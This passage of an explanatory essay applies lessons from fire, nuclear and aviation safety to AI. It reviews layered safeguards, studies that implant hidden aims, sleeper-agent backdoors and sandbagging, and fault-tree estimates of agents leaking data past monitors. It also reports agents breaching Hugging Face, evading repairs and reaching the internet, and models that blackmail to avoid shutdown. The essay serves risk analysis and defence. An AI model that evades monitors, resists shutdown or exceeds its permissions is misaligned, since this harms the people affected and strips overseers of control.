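| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours those they prefer | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform it | Cost |
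| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | All except deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; capability and collusion are unclear |
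| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | Capability, emergent misalignment, evaluation |

The three cheapest training methods, at the top of the table, have nearly the same weaknesses because they all fit into the standard way of training a model. A developer who used all three would still be unprotected under five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these methods is highly risky.

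Dung and Mai suggest that research money should often go to techniques whose weaknesses few others share, even if those techniques are less reliable alone. Yang's fixed rules are a small example of why this can work. Among affordable options, Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure that clearly threatens both. Only Scientist AI appears to avoid that problem, but it would probably be less capable than its rivals, so they think a publicly funded project is more likely to build it than a company racing its competitors.

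The favoured pair of safeguards, representation engineering and debate, may be weaker than it looks because both could fail together. Deception could defeat representation engineering, collusion could defeat debate, and an AI that deceives people seems more likely to collude as well. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in training a leading general-purpose model, either.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based more on argument than experiment. They count weaknesses without estimating how likely each one is, but a technique with one very likely weakness could be worse than another with three unlikely ones. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent in a few places, for instance on whether deception and collusion threaten iterated amplification. The paper also leaves out monitoring, evaluation and governance, which Dung and Mai expect to be valuable additions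 because they work so differently from training.

### An opponent that looks for the gap

An attacker can search for a gap in the safeguards and learn from failed attempts, while fire only passes through the openings it reaches. If three independent safeguards together let through 1 attempt in 1,000, someone who can make 1,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past them.

If the attacker can tell which safeguard stopped each attempt and keep whatever got past the earlier ones, they would need about ten tries per safeguard, or thirty in all, instead of a thousand. Companies can make this harder by not revealing which safeguard blocked a request and by suspending accounts after repeated attempts. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and warns against relying on even two nearly independent safeguards to stop such an attacker.

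An AI system may itself look for gaps in its safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they got around the company's first repair. Using a copy of the same AI as a guard may add little protection. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* pointed out that both would be misaligned for the same reason.

Greater capability could also be a common cause of failure. An AI that is better at hacking is more likely to escape a sandbox, one that is better at persuasion is more likely to talk an employee out of switching it off, and one that is better at recognising tests is more likely to pass them. A model that improved at all three would weaken all of those safeguards at once, even though they share no components. The case for adding layers is weakest here, because a superintelligence might defeat ten of them almost as easily as three.

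One partial remedy is a layer whose strength does not depend on how clever the AI is. Another reader of The Roots of Progress suggested building computer systems with a mathematical proof that they contain no bugs, which might be easier than making AI safe in general. Ghanem also regards formal proof as a way to restore independence between safeguards, but only for the kinds of fault it covers. If the proof was correct, even an AI that was better at hacking would have no bug to find in the software, but it could still persuade someone with a password to let it out.

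## Getting evidence and setting limits before an accident

Safeguards are easier to justify with evidence about which ones work, and developers can't rely on catastrophes to provide it. Engineers in other fields have found several substitutes. They deliberately cause failures, analyse accidents that have not happened, require an argument for safety before dangerous work starts, and move gradually to work where a failure would do more harm.

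### Failures made on purpose

In early 1958 the village of Aultsville, Ontario, was about to be flooded by the new St Lawrence Seaway. Canada's National Research Council took the opportunity to burn eight of the village's buildings, which let engineers learn something about how fire spreads in cities without waiting for a city to burn. They measured how much heat the fires radiated, which helps determine whether one building can ignite the next. Canada later used the results in its rules on the spacing of buildings.

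A full-scale fire can also show that a rule is too strict. Furnace tests of single beams suggested that bare steel becomes dangerously weak at around 600°C. In the mid-1990s British researchers built an eight-storey steel-framed block inside an old airship hangar at Cardington and lit a series of fires in it. Some of the bare beams reached about 1,000°C, but the floors stayed up. The concrete slabs had sagged and carried the load like a net, which could not happen in a test of a single beam.

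AI researchers can do something similar by training a flaw into a model and asking colleagues to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment at Anthropic. Developers often train a model using the scores of a second model, called a reward model. The researchers gave their model invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

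Four teams who did not know about the aim had three days to investigate the model. The three that could examine the model's internal activity and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

Four teams and one model are too few to establish a detection rate. Even if each team were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success would be 19% to 99%. The difference in access is more informative, because outside evaluators have often had little more access than the team that failed.

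Investigators did worse in a similar exercise at AISI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

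Attempts to repair a model can also fail. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts that provoked it, some responded more precisely to the trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

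The method's main weakness is that researchers must think of the flaw first. An engineer who burns a condemned house is studying a real house, but a model with an implanted flaw might differ from one that acquired a similar flaw by accident. The accidental flaw could be harder to find, perhaps because more of the training contributed to it, or easier, because nobody had trained the model to hide it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August safety assessment, uses this evidence fairly modestly, concluding from experience with deliberately bad training that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the company's current models.

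Researchers can avoid implanting a flaw by putting ordinary models in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted with fraud in such situations. Earlier work in the same series found models that would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. These failures are more natural than those from implanted flaws, but a scenario written to provoke a failure can't show how often it would happen elsewhere, and the model may recognise the test. Failures that researchers induce deliberately are better for testing detectors than for estimating risk.

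### Accidents on paper

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that have happened before. They often use a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. If two failures must both happen, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, assuming they are independent. If either would be enough, the probability is one minus the chance that neither happens. Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with event trees, like the one for a reactor that loses grid power, to estimate the risk from a whole plant.

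The first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power was the American government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review committee reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The study's ranking of the dangers proved more useful than its overall estimate. Regulators had concentrated on large broken pipes, but the study had ranked small leaks and human error as more important, and both contributed to the accident.

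The study's total is still hard to check. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the true rate were the study's one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 22% chance of at least one by now. If it were one per 2,000, there would have been a 29% chance of no more than one. The record is therefore compatible with both the study's figure and a risk ten times as high. Insurers' premiums in 1981 implied one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. If "serious" means a meltdown, the record makes that rate look too pessimistic, although plants also became safer after Three Mile Island.

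Fukushima is a more worrying case. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. In 2008 its own staff calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not strengthen the plant before waves of about 14 metres arrived in March 2011. The water disabled most of the emergency generators and the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. Even a careful estimate of the chance that each generator would fail by itself would have been nearly irrelevant, because a single flood could disable most of them.

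A fault tree for an AI agent is easy to draw. Suppose a company worries that an agent will send confidential data out of its systems. The agent has to attempt it, find a way out, and escape the attention of a monitor:

P(leak) = P(attempt) × P(way out) × P(monitor misses it).

Suppose the agent tries to leak data in one task in 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the sandbox has a usable hole and a 3% chance that the agent can misuse a permitted connection. Then the chance of at least one way out is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. If the monitor misses one attempt in ten, the agent will leak data in about five tasks per million.

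The company can measure some of these numbers by attacking its own sandbox. The chance of an attempt is much harder to measure, because it depends on the situation. A pump fails at roughly the same rate from month to month, but an agent may behave well for months and then be given an impossible task. In AISI's test in July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Using that rate in place of one in 1,000 raises the estimate from five leaks per million tasks to about 1,000. Neither rate is generally correct, since AISI's came from one unusual challenge and the one-in-1,000 rate is invented.

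The last number also depends on the first, because an agent that sets out to steal data may wait until the monitor is weak. The monitor's record against clumsy attempts will therefore understate how often it misses careful ones. If it missed 80% of careful attempts, the original estimate would rise eightfold.

Even so, a tree with poor numbers can help a company decide what to measure next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of an accident that had not happened, a "rogue deployment" in which AI agents would operate inside an AI company without its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The exercise is valuable partly because a single company can't easily tell whether its weaknesses are unusual.

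Analysts can also leave out a branch altogether, and a precise total would not reveal the omission. For example, a model might behave well at release, but some copies might become misaligned during use and influence others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises safety documents from OpenAI, xAI and Meta for not mentioning this danger. Anthropic's report on Mythos did analyse it, but Redwood Research thinks the analysis had little influence on the report's overall conclusions.

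*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for such lessons to apply. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. Risk assessment is a good example, because AI developers have no blueprint of a model's motives.

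### Making developers prove safety first

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain responded with regulations in 1992 that require the operator of an offshore platform to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough for its intended use. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. This shifted the burden of proof to the operator, which has to show that it has dealt with the dangers, including those nobody has written a rule about, rather than leaving an inspector with a checklist to find something wrong.

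A safety case can also become paperwork supporting what everyone already believes. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished not long before, did not identify the danger. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years.

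OpenAI adopted the idea for AI training in September 2026, after that summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

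By then OpenAI had already begun another pause. According to its later account, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out what had changed:

- Frontier training has no live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.
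- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.
- A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. The company had concluded from the Hugging Face breach that isolated computing environments were not enough by themselves.

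The 35-second stop is impressive, but the main problem in July was the late alarm, which went off eight days after OpenAI's agents began to attack Hugging Face. The automatic halt and the wider monitoring are probably more important, because they shorten the time before anyone gives the order to stop. The reviews are harder to judge because OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether to accept it, whereas on an oil platform a regulator decides whether to accept the operator's safety case.

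Anthropic's risk report is the closest thing to a public safety case from a frontier developer. Its section on misalignment relies on eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which matters because monitoring after the event can help only with reversible ones. It bases another of the eight claims, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour.

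The combined strength of these supports depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone begins with even odds that a model has such a flaw, and each support cuts those odds to a third. Four independent supports would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four relied on the same tests, they would count as one, and the probability would be 25%. The supports must overlap somewhat, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models also came partly from testing them.

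In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was correct, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

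The two judgements are compatible because the reviewers had a different reason for thinking the risk was low. A model is safe if it would not or could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tried to support both claims in its report by describing its alignment training and safeguards as well as the limits of its models' abilities. The reviewers relied mainly on those limits. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they even concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

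This kind of reassurance is temporary. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, its developer learns very little about whether the next one will be safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had given the same reason a year earlier, agreeing that the risk was low partly because the models had limited abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the changes between Anthropic's first and second risk reports of 2026, points out that the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

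METR has reached similar verdicts on a separate danger, that AI will automate research and development so quickly that people lose track of it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers said they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only the report's evidence. They agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

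By November the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger becomes serious, so it is not much use if experts with extensive access to the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

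The October review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. Later reviewers should have more information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, including rules on disputes and conflicts of interest.

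*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last problem is the most serious, because better access would let METR find out more, but Anthropic could still train a model that METR had concluded was too dangerous. METR has criticised the risk reports bluntly, which is some evidence that social ties have not made it timid.

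Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing their own hypotheses and publishing the evidence so that readers don't have to trust their judgement. Publication would also help rival companies copy each other's precautions, which they find hard to share privately.

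This argues strongly against treating a safety case as proof, but less strongly against requiring one. A developer that has to write down why it believes a training run is safe may discover it has no good reason. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing most of this work before the final training run. That seems wise, since a developer that has already spent heavily on a model will be reluctant to find fault with it.

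A licensing requirement legally places the burden of proof on the developer, who may not proceed until an authority agrees. American drug regulation shows what this can achieve. After a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug in the United States. In the early 1960s the federal reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for better evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in other countries. The manufacturer never obtained approval, and the United States largely escaped a disaster that left thousands of babies elsewhere with severe disabilities.

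Kelsey only had to find the evidence for thalidomide's safety unconvincing, not prove that the drug was dangerous. METR has done roughly the same with Anthropic's risk reports. But drug reviewers can ask for a clinical trial, and they know approximately what a good one looks like. Some bills before Congress would require approval for advanced AI models, and a regulator would have to decide what evidence to ask for while the science is still immature. It could not demand certainty without rejecting every model, and accepting any well-written argument would repeat the mistakes of the Nimrod case.

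### Raising the stakes slowly

Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, had made about 2,000 flights before he lost control of a glider in 1896 and fell to his death. The news prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright to start working on flight. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how they tried to avoid dying the same way. They decided that control was the main difficulty and worked on it for years before adding an engine. Wilbur reasoned that if a pilot could control the machine, a motor failure would mean a slow descent instead of a disastrous fall.

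The Wright brothers sometimes flew their gliders from the ground like kites, so that a crash would hurt nobody. When they went up themselves, they stayed low and flew over soft sand. They also found the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, and built a wind tunnel to make their own. They flew with an engine in December 1903, after hundreds of controlled glides. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley had given priority to power, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before they succeeded.

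The Wrights could limit the harm from a mistake by flying low, even without knowing what the mistake would be. Ignoring air resistance, a person who falls three metres hits the ground at about 8 metres per second, and one who falls thirty metres at about 24. The same aerodynamics also apply to a glider at both heights, so what the Wrights learned near the ground was still true higher up.

The Wrights' method did not make flying safe. In 1908 a crash during a demonstration for the army badly injured Orville and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Roots of Progress also notes that the Wrights were lucky that the danger of flying was obvious. Early X-ray technicians did not know that radiation was harmful, so they calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and many later had their hands amputated. The essay does not claim that the Wrights' approach would transfer directly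 to AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure, with capability in place of height. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The reviews introduced in November add steps between research, internal use and release.

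In August, the company applied the same idea to training by postponing its largest planned run to try smaller ones first. Such caution is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The right size for each step depends on how much the developer learned from the previous one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a tester who knows nothing about the system beyond its test results, a stage as long as all the earlier ones together has an even chance of passing without a failure, but one ten times as long has only a 1 in 11 chance. Going from 1,000 trusted users to a million is a much larger step than it may appear, unless the developer has other reasons for confidence. Small steps also mean fewer people suffer when something goes wrong.

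Staged release works poorly for dangers that begin before release. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, which should have been one of the lowest stages. OpenAI's new research controls sensibly treat training itself as dangerous, but that leaves no obvious equivalent of the kite as a safe first test. A developer can study a smaller model first, but Anthropic's risk report lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

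A company can also misjudge whether a model has reached a limit, or ignore the limit. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face breach might already have passed OpenAI's limits. The company's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, and the promise to halt is voluntary, although the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt a policy of this general kind.

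A company can drop a voluntary limit when it becomes a burden. Anthropic's policy once committed the company to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that the current version has dropped this commitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the change was needed for flexibility and argues that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He may be right about influence, but a limit is most useful when it is difficult to keep, and a developer that must stay at the frontier will find it hard to stop alone.

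### The case against waiting for proof

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the rule that nobody should try anything new without first proving it safe. He argued that people discover most dangers by trying things, so a ban on trials also prevents them from learning how to make those things safer. Under the rule, the loss of a benefit also doesn't count as a harm. Wildavsky pointed out that an activity is often both dangerous and protective. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack while running, but regular exercise lowers the risk overall, so banning jogging because of the danger during a run would cause more deaths.

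Drug licensing provides evidence both for and against this view. British doctors were using beta-blockers, a class of heart medicine, for several purposes years before American regulators approved them, and critics blamed the delay for thousands of deaths. When people die for lack of a medicine, their families rarely know it, so regulators hear much less about them than about the victims of a bad drug. Wildavsky also thought that societies become safer as they get richer, because wealth pays for things like better housing and hospitals. The history of fire in England partly supports this, since rising incomes helped to replace timber with brick.

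He preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm nobody predicted, to trying to prevent every danger. A society that spends heavily on preventing one imagined accident has less left to deal with others. This is a good objection to requiring a hospital to prove that its new scheduling software could never fail.

Wildavsky recommended accepting small dangers to learn how to avoid large ones, which makes sense only if the trial itself carries no large danger. The philosopher Robert Goodin had objected in *No Moral Nukes* (1980) that trial and error suits only hazards whose damage will be small or will become apparent in time to act. Resilience also requires that somebody survive to recover. After an irretrievable failure, a society could not use its wealth or hospitals, or apply what it had learned from the trial.

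When an accident could kill everyone, even a small reduction in its probability can justify a delay. Suppose a more capable AI would save a million lives a year, so that a million people would die if it were delayed by a year. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,300. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of research would remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay. But anyone who expects no useful research from that year should reject it, however large the risk, because the million people would die and the danger would be the same afterwards.

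Wildavsky would probably reply that a vague possibility of extinction could be used to forbid almost anything, and that people who forbid things also make mistakes. A country that gave up advanced AI, for example, might lack the tools to stop the next pandemic. The demand for proof therefore has to be specific. The Wrights could not have proved their aircraft safe without flying it, so a rule requiring that proof first would have prevented anyone from flying, but they could show that a fall of a few metres onto sand would probably not kill them.

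A reasonable rule for AI would similarly require a developer to show before a trial that a failure would be survivable, but not that failure was impossible. Most uses of current AI would pass easily. For frontier models, the best evidence of survivability is still that they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is what METR relied on in October. A developer can't use that evidence for a new model that is meant to be more capable than the last.
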